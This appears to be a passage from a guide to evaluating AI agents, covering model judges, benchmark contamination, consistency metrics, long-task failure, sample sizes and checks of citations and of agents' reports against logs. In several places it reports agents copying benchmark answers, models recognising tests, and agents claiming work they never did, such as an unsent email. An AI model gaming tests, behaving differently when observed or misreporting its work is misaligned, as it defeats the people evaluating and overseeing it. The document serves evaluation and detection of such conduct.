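Many benchmarks now use a language model as a grader, because a program can't easily judge whether advice is clear or a summary is complete. Some give the grader a lot of evidence. In *ClawBench* (2026), which tests everyday online tasks, the grader compares a detailed record of the agent's run with a record of a person doing the same task. The agent may take a different route if it reaches an equivalent result.

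*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 300 tasks that combines model judges with ordinary programs. It collects three kinds of evidence: the log of the agent's actions, records kept by the services the agent used, and a snapshot of the files and other results at the end. The agent can't see the tools that collect this evidence. For example, if an agent reports that it sent an email, the mail service's record can confirm it. *ClawTrack* (2026) describes a later system that uses the same three kinds of evidence.

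Programs in Claw-Eval check anything that has a definite rule, and a model judges the rest. The score for a run is:

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)

Completion measures how much of the task the agent did, and robustness measures how well it recovered from temporary tool failures. The weights α and β add up to 1. If a program finds that the agent broke a safety rule, safety and the whole score both become zero, so an agent can't make up for a forbidden action by doing the rest of the job well.

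Ye and colleagues tested whether a model judge could do all of this alone. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the full conversation, every tool call and the source code of the grading programs. It still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined system had found, and 15 of the 118 robustness problems. When they added the services' records, the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. It apparently had the evidence but failed to apply the rules reliably, and it sometimes excused the agent's behavior.

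With only 27 violations, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 28% and 63%. The experiment also used only one judge model, and a stronger one might miss fewer violations. Even so, it makes little sense to ask a model whether the permit agent changed somebody else's application when a program can compare the records.

When a test can only be scored by a judge, Zhu and colleagues advise checking the judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people. People should grade a sample of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The evaluator should then count wrongly passed and wrongly failed runs separately, because an overall agreement rate can hide one kind of error. If people pass 90 of 100 runs, a judge that passes all 100 will agree with them 90% of the time but miss every failure.

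The model judge in HackDetect shows why errors should be counted separately for flagged and cleared runs, because it was reliable only when it flagged a run for copying. On 53 Frontier Science logs that people had also labelled, it flagged 31 runs, and 29 of those had copied. Of the 22 runs it cleared, 9 had copied, and people judged only 10 to be genuine solutions.

Knowing these error rates, an evaluator can correct a score. Suppose clerks find that the city's judge passes 95% of correct replies and 40% of wrong ones. If p is the true share of correct replies, the judge will pass this share of all replies:

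q = 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p)

If the judge passes 84%, then p = (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 80%. The correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. A new agent may make more convincing mistakes, so the clerks should check a fresh sample whenever the agent changes.

### Simulated users

Benchmarks such as τ-bench use a simulated customer, which makes conversations easy to repeat but means the results also depend on how the simulation behaves. The simulated customer usually has a written goal and the facts it needs. A real person may leave out an important fact because it seems irrelevant, misunderstand a question or give up halfway.

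Sierra provides some evidence that such details matter. In a voice version of its benchmark, simulated callers can have accents, interrupt the agent and call from noisy places over poor connections. The best voice agents completed between 31% and 51% of tasks in quiet conditions without interruptions, and between 26% and 38% in the more realistic conditions. Sierra often traced the failures to a misheard name or email address, which prevented the agent from confirming the caller's identity. Because the callers were simulated, the results can't show how closely either set of conditions matches real calls.

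The choice of model to play the user also matters. In Claw-Eval's conversation tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 both played the user and judged the answers, which might have favoured Claude models. Ye and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in those roles. Claude Opus 4.6 still came first among the three agents they retested, and its lead didn't shrink. This is good evidence against favouritism in this comparison, but all three simulated users could still differ from real people in the same way.

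In the same conversations, how well an agent chose and ordered its questions correlated strongly with its success rate (r = 0.87), while the length of the conversation barely correlated with it (r = 0.07). But part of the first correlation may come from the scoring, since the grading criteria in these tasks covered the quality of the questions as well as the final answer. The simulated users were also designed to reveal information gradually, whereas real people may volunteer it all at once or never mention it.

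To check its own simulated residents, the city could compare their messages with real ones in length, spelling and missing facts, and compare when each group gives up. It could then test two versions of the agent on the simulated residents and on a small group of real ones. If a different version does better with each group, the city shouldn't use the simulation to choose between the two versions.

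### Leaked answers

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a memorized solution instead of solving the problem. This can happen even when the environment works correctly, and the log may look normal.

SWE-bench Verified became the best-known example. Its 500 tasks come from real problems in open-source Python projects. The agent receives the code from before the repair and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI introduced this version in August 2024 after experts removed many faulty tasks from an earlier set. AI companies widely used it to compare models.

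In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. One test required a specific function name that wasn't in the description. Because the auditors chose tasks that o3 had struggled with, the rate for the whole benchmark may be much lower. The faulty tasks they found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

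The company also used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about the tasks, with 15 turns to draw out details they could have learned only in training. Every model reproduced some of the original solutions or descriptions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and the exact change that had fixed it. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. A higher score could therefore reflect more memorization of the benchmark as well as better programming.

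OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It has longer tasks, and in the February tests the company found much less evidence of contamination. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

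For this audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and studying earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers more often found tests that would let an incomplete solution pass. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both could have missed faults in those tasks.

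If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% overall, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solves every sound one. Some tests may be too lenient, and some models may guess or remember an unstated requirement. The score alone doesn't show which explanation applies.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail. The trail should include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. The second score is especially useful to a buyer because if one agent leads another on the full benchmark but not on the cleaner set, its lead may come from faulty tasks.

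### When scores stop separating agents

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish between the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and expert-curated ones lasted longer. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference to saturation, although it may still help prevent leaks.

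When a benchmark can no longer rank the best agents, developers usually write harder tasks. But *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) shows that the scoring is often to blame. Hu rescored published runs from eight benchmarks. In ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests, the ten best agents had different contest scores but tied when the grader recorded only whether each had beaten the median human.

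Hu recommends partial credit based on the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's result and a dated reference result, with an upper and lower limit. Each doubling of a program's speed then earns equal credit, up to the limit. In a repeat of Terminal-Bench, models that had tied under pass-or-fail grading differed more than tenfold on the underlying quantity. The method suits tasks with a measurable result, such as speed. It would help less with the permit agent, since a resident who applies for the wrong permit benefits little from being nearly right.

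Agents still fail many tasks on newer benchmarks. In March 2026, Sierra added a banking test in which agents must search 698 company documents before acting on a customer's account. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of tasks, and performance rose only to about 40% when agents received the necessary documents directly. Models have improved since then. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *ShellBench* reported 53,100 runs across 12 models. GPT-6 Astra came first, but even the best agents failed nearly four tasks in ten.

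A low score doesn't show that a benchmark is valid, however. Some of the unsolved tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 turned out to be faulty, and SWE-Bench Pro also looked difficult when it was new. An evaluator should audit a hard benchmark before concluding that agents lack the ability it is supposed to measure.

### Models that recognise a test

Sometimes a model can tell that it is taking a test. While solving one SWE-bench Verified task, GPT-5.2 recalled which version of the software had introduced an option and reasoned that hidden tests would check for it. The agents that searched for AssistantBench's answers online had also worked out which benchmark they were taking.

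A model that recognises a test may try to satisfy the grader instead of the user. It may also follow rules more carefully than in ordinary use, which would make safety test results look too good. But it may recognise a test and behave no differently. To check whether its behaviour changes, evaluators can give it two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and compare what it does.

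Searching the logs for remarks about tests can help, but a model may detect a test without leaving such a remark. Evaluators should therefore also remove clues that a case is a test. The permit agent might identify test cases because every test resident has a tidy file, an invented street name and a question that matches exactly one rule. The city could base its cases on real questions and files, with personal details changed and the usual errors left in. It could also mix these cases with residents' ordinary questions, using a copy of the database so that no test application reaches a clerk.

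## Measuring whether success repeats

Even on a sound benchmark, running each task once doesn't show whether an agent would succeed at the same task again, which a deployer needs to know. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs. The steady agent always solves the same six tasks out of every ten and always fails the other four, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving any task. Both will score about 60% if each task is run once.

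To tell them apart, the tester has to run every task several times. Rabanser and colleagues have a measure for this, outcome consistency. For each task they calculate p, the share of runs that succeeded, and then they average over all tasks:

C<sub>out</sub> = mean of (2p − 1)²

A task counts as 1 in the average if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and as 0 if the agent solves it half the time. For the steady agent, p is always 1 or 0, so its outcome consistency is 1. The erratic agent's outcome consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

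Two other measures are easier to picture. The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs at a task, and pass@k is the chance that it succeeds in at least one. With five runs, the two agents compare as follows.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Passes all five runs (pass^5) | 0.60 | 0.08 |
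| Passes at least one of five (pass@5) | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The tester has to calculate pass^5 for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall success rate to the fifth power would give 0.08 for both agents, which is far too low for the steady one.

The steady agent isn't always the better choice when a program can recognise a correct result, because a developer can run the erratic agent until it produces one. Five attempts will nearly always be enough. This doesn't work for permit advice, because a program that could recognise the right answer would make the agent unnecessary. Two neighbours planning identical decks might therefore get different answers from the erratic agent.

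Five runs estimate p only roughly. An agent with an even chance of success on every task has a true outcome consistency of 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and on average it will score 0.20. The erratic agent would score about 0.23 instead of 0.04. A tester should therefore compare consistency scores only between agents that had the same number of runs.

The consistency formula has changed. An early version of the study mistakenly gave a task 0 unless all its runs had the same outcome, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their results. Consistency figures from that version are too low and not comparable with the current ones.

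### The four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and score each from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

The researchers also measure how consistent an agent's actions are across runs, with one score for how often each type of action occurs and another for the order. Suppose the permit agent looks up the address, reads the rule and answers, but on the next run reads the rule before it looks up the address. The mix of actions is identical, so the agent scores 1 for frequency. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the three steps, so the agent scores 0.33 for order. Another measure covers how consistent the agent's use of time and money is. If the standard deviation of an agent's costs across runs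 is half the average cost, the agent scores e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 0.61.

Robustness is how well an agent keeps up its success rate when conditions get worse:

R = min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1)

The researchers measure robustness to faults such as a tool that times out, harmless changes to the environment such as a new date format, and reworded requests. The score is the agent's success rate under these conditions divided by its normal success rate, so an agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. A mediocre agent can therefore get an excellent score. The most robust agent on Princeton's tracker scores 0.99 but completes only about half its tasks.

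Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence helps people foresee its failures. It has three measures. Calibration compares confidence with results. The tester sorts the runs into groups by stated confidence and calculates

calibration error = Σ (n<sub>b</sub> / N) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

where n<sub>b</sub> is the number of runs in group b, N is the total number of runs, and the other two terms are the success rate and average confidence within the group. The calibration score is 1 minus this error.

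Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The tester pairs every successful run with every failed one and calculates the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident in the successful run. An agent that assigns confidence at random scores about 0.5.

The Brier score combines the two. It takes the squared gap between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

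Brier score = 1 − mean of (c − y)²

Most textbooks leave out the subtraction, so that lower scores are better.

Suppose two versions of the permit agent each get 80 of 100 cases right. Version A reports 80% confidence on every case, while Version B reports 90% on the cases it gets right and 30% on those it gets wrong.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.86 |
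| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Version A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which cases a clerk should check. The city should prefer Version B, even though it is less well calibrated, because sending every case below 50% confidence to a clerk would catch all 20 mistakes.

For safety, the researchers write down rules for the task, such as verifying a customer's identity, and a model judge looks for violations. Each violation gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is

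S = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits a very serious violation in 1% of them. Partly for this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score). They recommend treating any drop in safety separately, so that good scores elsewhere can't make up for it.

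### What happened when 15 models repeated their tasks

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after a check for errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats the tools used. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

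Where a model allowed it, they also set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, so this removed the most obvious source of variation. Results still differed between runs, which rounding in the calculations or server load can cause. The agents might have been less consistent at higher temperatures.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily and overall reliability rose only a little. τ-bench saw moderate gains and GAIA hardly any. The parts of reliability moved differently:

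- **Consistency** remained low. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another run. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task.
- **Robustness** to faulty tools and changed formats was close to the maximum for most models. Rewording the request caused more trouble, and its effect varied a lot from model to model.
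- **Predictability** improved in one respect. Recent models were better calibrated, but their discrimination improved only on τ-bench. On GAIA it stayed flat, and in some of the newest models it got worse.
- **Safety** improved, with far fewer violations among the newest models. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

Agents can cope with a broken tool but not with a rephrased request, which is odd. Part of the explanation could be that GPT-4o sometimes changed a request's meaning when rephrasing it, so a different result would not be the agent's fault. The tool failures were also fairly simple, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the environment changes an agent would meet in use.

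The weak discrimination matters most for a deployer who wants to review only doubtful cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most accurate of the 15, with 79.2% on GAIA and 80.8% on τ-bench according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, but its average discrimination was 0.54, barely better than guessing. The best agent on this measure reached 0.75.

Results also depend heavily on the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. A city that saw only the higher figure might expect too much of GPT-5.5 on permit questions.

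Before the final version of the study, the Princeton researchers found some of the faults that a benchmark audit looks for. Agents could open a folder containing GAIA's answers, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to copies of the answers online. A missing software component also made every task with an Excel file fail. Both kinds of fault can inflate measured consistency, because an agent that copies the answer succeeds every time and one that can't open the file fails every time. The researchers fixed these problems and blocked the common websites that host the answers.

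In late November 2026, the tracker still covered 15 agents. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't show whether later models such as GPT-6 Astra repeat their successes more often. Each benchmark also used only one harness, and a different harness could change the results.

### Whether reliability needs its own measures

Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models will not make it unnecessary to measure consistency and calibration, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and developers keep writing harder tasks as agents improve. They accept that a perfect agent would not need these measurements, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and is also perfectly calibrated if it always claims to be certain.

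The arithmetic supports the reply at current success rates. An agent that succeeds in 99% of runs must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96, however its failures are distributed across tasks. At 80%, roughly where the best agents in the study stood, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. Measuring it therefore tells a deployer a lot about an agent at 80%, but would add almost nothing if agents reached 99%.

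The objection is stronger against the Brier score. An agent that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% scores 0.76, while one that is right 99% of the time and always says 99% scores 0.99. Neither agent's stated confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. Some of the improvement in predictability may therefore reflect improvement in accuracy, so a tester should look at discrimination separately.

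The other objection is that people don't always want consistency. Someone who asks an agent twice for ten café names wants ten new names the second time. An agent that varies its approach may also find a better one, even if this makes its work harder to check. The researchers reply that users of their measures can leave out or reweight any that don't suit the job. This is sensible, but it means no single reliability ranking will suit every buyer. The city would want its permit agent to give the same answer every time but needn't care whether it looks up the address or the rule first.

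### Easy questions, many times over

Inconsistency also appears in models without tools, on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

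On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. They scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and every variation in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, with 92.4%. The least reliable of the 18 models scored 80.1 percentage points lower on the strict measure than on the lenient one.

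The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and these figures don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on image questions than on text questions. A permit agent that reads only typed rules might do considerably better than one that has to interpret a photograph of a deck.

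Kelly and colleagues used single questions so that tools and harnesses wouldn't affect the results. ShellBench tests whole agents, and even the best failed nearly four tasks in ten. Its 100 everyday tasks combine short requests with a realistic mess of emails, spreadsheets, receipts and calendars, according to *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The average success rate is about the same as for the steady and erratic agents, so we can't tell from it which of the two the real agents resemble. Each model ran each task about 44 times, which is plenty to find out, and Radar Digital reports that the study did find problems with consistency. It also reports safety failures in 15.7% of attempts.

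### Why long tasks fail more often

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time sounds dependable. If a task has 100 steps, every step has to succeed, and mistakes are independent and permanent, its chance of finishing the task is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing every step falls below one half at the 69th. Multiplying the chances this way shows how an agent can do well on short tasks and poorly on long ones without any special weakness in long work. But real agents may not follow this rule. An agent may do better than the rule predicts if it runs its own tests and corrects its mistakes, and worse if early mistakes or a long message history make later steps harder.

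Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to find out. The tester divides a long task into stages and starts the agent at the beginning of each one, with all the earlier work already done correctly. Multiplying the success rates for the stages gives a predicted success rate for the whole task. The tester then lets the same agent do the whole task by itself and compares:

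Γ = ln(predicted success / observed success)

Peng and colleagues call Γ the horizon residual. It is zero if the agent does as well as predicted, positive if it does worse and negative if it does better. In their example, an agent must make four repairs to a program and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it starts from correct code. The predicted success rate for all four is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, Γ is 1.41, which means it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A tester who saw only the 10% could not tell how much of the failure came from having to make four repairs.

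A positive Γ could have several causes. The agent might have damaged the code early on, lost sight of the goal or stopped checking its work. To narrow down the cause, the tester can change one thing at a time, for example by clearing the agent's message history between stages, and see whether the gap shrinks.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's earlier work makes its later work harder. Peng and colleagues describe ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 programming problems arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures later in the chains, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code. They also describe an experiment in which researchers kept the length of the history fixed, and models did better when it contained fewer errors.

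SWE-Milestone, in which agents develop a program through a series of milestones, shows a larger gap. Agents scored about 80% or more when they attempted the milestones separately, but the best score for continuous work was 38.03%. On one project, the same agent scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% on continuous work. These results are less informative than they look because later milestones depend on earlier ones, so some decline would occur even if no stage became harder. Peng and colleagues also point out that the separate scores must be combined before they can be compared with the product rule.

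Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied what goes wrong as tasks get longer. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it, so that a simple task wouldn't count as long just because an agent took 50 steps to do it. Buying a pair of wireless headphones for under $200, for instance, takes at least eight actions. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps in the middle or by joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

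As the tasks grew, mistakes in planning and memory became the main failures, such as doing steps in the wrong order or forgetting a restriction the user set at the start. The simplest version of the product rule has the same risks at every step, so it would not predict this change. But the finding depends on a model judge's reading of the logs. On a trial set of 40 runs, the judge's agreement with expert labels was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two human annotators was only 0.61, so the categories are somewhat open to interpretation. The agents used GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, and newer ones may forget less.

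A city should test the permit agent on whole applications. If it tested the address lookup, the choice of permit and the submission separately, it would miss any mistake that the agent carried from one step to the next.

### How many runs a claim needs

An agent that fails a task one time in ten still has a 59% chance of succeeding in five runs out of five, so five successes are weak evidence that it is reliable. Detecting rare failures takes many more runs, and severe failures are usually rare.

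Suppose the permit agent completes 300 runs without altering the wrong resident's file. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. So 300 clean runs are barely enough to rule out a rate above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the city handles 10,000 applications a year, a 1% rate would mean about 100 wrongly altered files.

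After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that it is below one in a thousand, the city would need about 3,000 failure-free runs. A single failure would sharply increase the number of runs needed.

| Claim about the success rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 98% | 149 | 236 |
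| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The city should choose the number of runs beforehand, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding runs until the result looks good enough. It should also allow for some failures in the test. An agent with a true success rate of 99%, above the 98% the city wants to show, would get through 149 runs without a failure only 22% of the time.

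The table assumes that every run is a new, independent case, not a repeat of an earlier one. Suppose a tester runs 20 tasks five times each, for 100 runs in total. The erratic agent succeeds or fails independently on each run, with the same probability every time, so the standard error of its success rate is about 5 percentage points. With the steady agent, the four extra runs of each task only repeat the first result, so the tester has just 20 independent results and the standard error is about 11 points.

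The same problem affects the 26 airline tasks in the reliability study. Running each task five times gives 130 runs, but if an agent with an 80% success rate tends to pass or fail the same tasks every time, the standard error could be nearly 8 points. The 1.3-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on this benchmark is therefore very weak evidence about which would serve airline customers better.

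Peng and colleagues recommend bootstrapping over tasks, which allows for this. The tester draws a random sample of tasks from the test set, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the runs of each task together. The tester then recalculates the score for thousands of such samples to see how much it varies.

Measuring the extra difficulty of long tasks takes even more runs, because an agent rarely completes such tasks. In the example with four repairs, suppose the tester has 100 runs of each repair and 100 of the whole task. Under Peng and colleagues' approximation, the agent's shortfall could be anywhere from about twofold to nearly eightfold. About 90% of the statistical uncertainty (the variance) comes from the runs of the whole task, so more runs of single repairs would barely narrow that range.

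The cost is often manageable. The runs by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $1.84 each, so 300 would cost about $550. A task that takes an agent hours will cost far more. With a limited budget, the city could run several hundred different cases once each to estimate the success rate, then repeat perhaps 50 of them five times to see how consistent the agent is. The mix of cases should match the mix of residents' questions, since 300 successful runs on decks and sheds wouldn't show whether the agent can handle questions about swimming pools.

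## Measuring whether statements and actions match the facts

An agent can succeed at the same task every time and still misquote a rule or report work it never did. An evaluator tests grounding by comparing the agent's factual claims with the sources it cites, comparing its account of its work with the log, and checking that the files, fields and accounts it acted on exist. These checks need different evidence, so a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another. They also don't address the older question of symbol grounding, which is whether the agent's words mean anything to it.

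### Checking claims against their sources

An answer usually contains several claims, and some may be right while others are wrong, so the evaluator splits it into single claims that make sense on their own. For example, "It takes ten days" becomes "The design review takes ten days." A condition has to stay with the claim it limits, because "Decks need no permit if they are under 30 inches high" becomes false if the evaluator cuts it after "permit".

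The evaluator then sets aside the sentences that need no evidence. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to train research agents, uses a model judge for this. A sentence needs a citation if it introduces a concrete fact, number, comparison or attribution. Opening phrases, transitions and summaries of claims already cited don't need one. A claim that needs a citation but has none scores zero, so an agent can't avoid the check by leaving out its sources.

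For each remaining claim, the evaluator finds the relevant passage in the cited source and chooses a label. The claim is supported if the passage establishes it, contradicted if the passage rules it out, and unsupported if the passage does neither. An unsupported claim may still be true, for example if the agent cited the wrong section of the rules. The share of claims supported is

P = supported claims / all claims checked

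Suppose a resident asks the permit agent about a deck, and its answer contains five claims.

| Claim | What the cited source contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The house is in a historic district. | The resident's file lists the district. | Supported |
| A deck this high needs a building permit. | The rule requires one. | Supported |
| Decks in historic districts need a design review. | The rule requires one. | Supported |
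| The review takes ten days. | The rule allows 30 days and sets a minimum of 15. | Contradicted |
| The review costs $80. | The cited page does not mention a fee. | Unsupported |

Here P is 3/5, or 60%. If the city checks 200 such answers and finds that 960 of 1,000 claims are supported, P is 96%, below its target of 99%. The 40 unsupported claims could all be in 8 answers or spread over 40, so the share of residents who received at least one could be from 4% to 20%. The city should report that share as well. It should also set its rules for splitting answers into claims before the evaluation, since splitting an agent's correct sentences into more claims raises its score.

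An evaluation also needs a rule for citations that support only part of a statement. In *DEEPRUBRIC*'s separate test of citation relevance, a passage passes if it supports some of the statement's key points. That is reasonable for finding irrelevant links but too lenient for checking permit advice, because a passage saying that a deck needs a building permit would pass as evidence that it needs both a building permit and a design review.

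### How often research agents cite accurately

Most studies of citation accuracy test research agents, which search the web and write long reports with links. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a method for opening each link, checking whether the page is on topic, and then comparing the page with the claim.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) focuses on links to pages that do not exist, which many benchmarks don't check for. Leaving these links out of the count can inflate citation accuracy. If a report has 100 citations, of which 10 have dead links and 81 support their claims, its accuracy is 81%, but a tester who excludes the dead links will calculate 90%.

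The same study summarises two earlier benchmarks. One used 100 PhD-level research tasks, and the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. The other, DRACO, took 100 tasks from real use of the search service Perplexity, and the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The benchmarks used different tasks and scoring, so DRACO's lower figures don't show that agents became worse at citing.

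The first of these benchmarks, *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), also counted the citations that supported their claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research averaged about 111 per report, far more than any other system, but its citation accuracy was notably lower than that of Perplexity's research agent. Newer products have replaced these systems, but the results are still a good reason to report both the number and the share of claims that are supported.

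When several agents work on one report, the evaluator may also want to know which one made a mistake. One agent might misread a page, and a second might then faithfully repeat the mistake from the first one's summary. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a way to check each agent separately. The researchers ran three open-source research systems on 20 tasks and sampled up to 10 sentences per agent on each task, or roughly 200 sentences per agent. They discarded sentences that needed no citation and traced the rest to the material the agent had received. A developer can then fix the agent that introduced the error.

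### NIST's probes

NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes tools that check an agent's claims while it works. Each tool, called a probe, is a model that uses strict criteria to judge a claim against documents that people have chosen as trustworthy. NIST built an open-source research agent to test the idea. The agent takes a question and a collection of documents, judges every passage for relevance, writes a report with citations and runs the probes on each citation.

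The three demonstration probes look for different faults:

- **Faithfulness:** Does the source support the claim? The permit agent would fail if it cited a rule about fences for a claim about decks.
- **Completeness:** Does the text reflect the source's full message? The agent would fail if it quoted the exemption for small sheds but left out the exception for flood zones.
- **Sufficiency:** Is the source strong enough for the claim? The agent would fail if it wrote that the city always approves such decks and cited one approved application.

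Each probe returns a verdict and an explanation of how the source does or doesn't support the claim. The system stores these results in an audit trail, a machine-readable record that links the agent's conclusions to the evidence. If a resident complains about wrong advice, a clerk can see which passage the agent relied on and why the probe accepted it.

A developer can run the probes during the agent's work or afterwards. Running them during the work gives immediate feedback that could stop a faulty claim from reaching the resident. But the probes then become part of the system under test, and an agent that rewrites its answer until a probe accepts it may still be wrong. The city would need a separate check, such as clerks grading a sample of the final answers. NIST describes the work on probes as early research, so a deployer should measure the probes' error rates before relying on them.

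### Comparing the agent's report with its work

An agent's final message often includes claims about what it did, such as "I submitted your application." No rulebook can confirm this. The evaluator has to look at the log and at the systems that the agent used:

1. Save a copy of the database before the run.
2. List every action that the agent reports in its final message.
3. For each reported change, compare the database before and after the run.
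4. For actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, find the tool call and its result in the log. For messages to other people, check the mail service's record.
5. Mark each reported action as confirmed or unconfirmed.

The evaluator needs the copy from before the run to tell what the agent changed. If the resident had already submitted the application the week before, an evaluator who looked only at the final database would wrongly credit the agent with submitting it. A tool call isn't enough evidence either, because the call may have failed.

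The share of reported actions confirmed is

A = confirmed actions / all reported actions

Suppose the permit agent tells the resident that it read the house's file, submitted the building application and emailed a copy. The log contains the text of the file, and the database has one new application with the right details, but the mail service has no record of an email. Two of the three statements match the records, so A is 2/3, or 67%. The city claimed in its release decision that every reported submission is in the database, and this run satisfies that claim even though the agent told the resident about an email it never sent.

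### False reports of finished work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents misreport their work when nothing prevents them from finishing it. They gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service or planning a software team's next few weeks. The files for each job were short enough for every model to process at once. They also told the agents to report how they had scoped their review.

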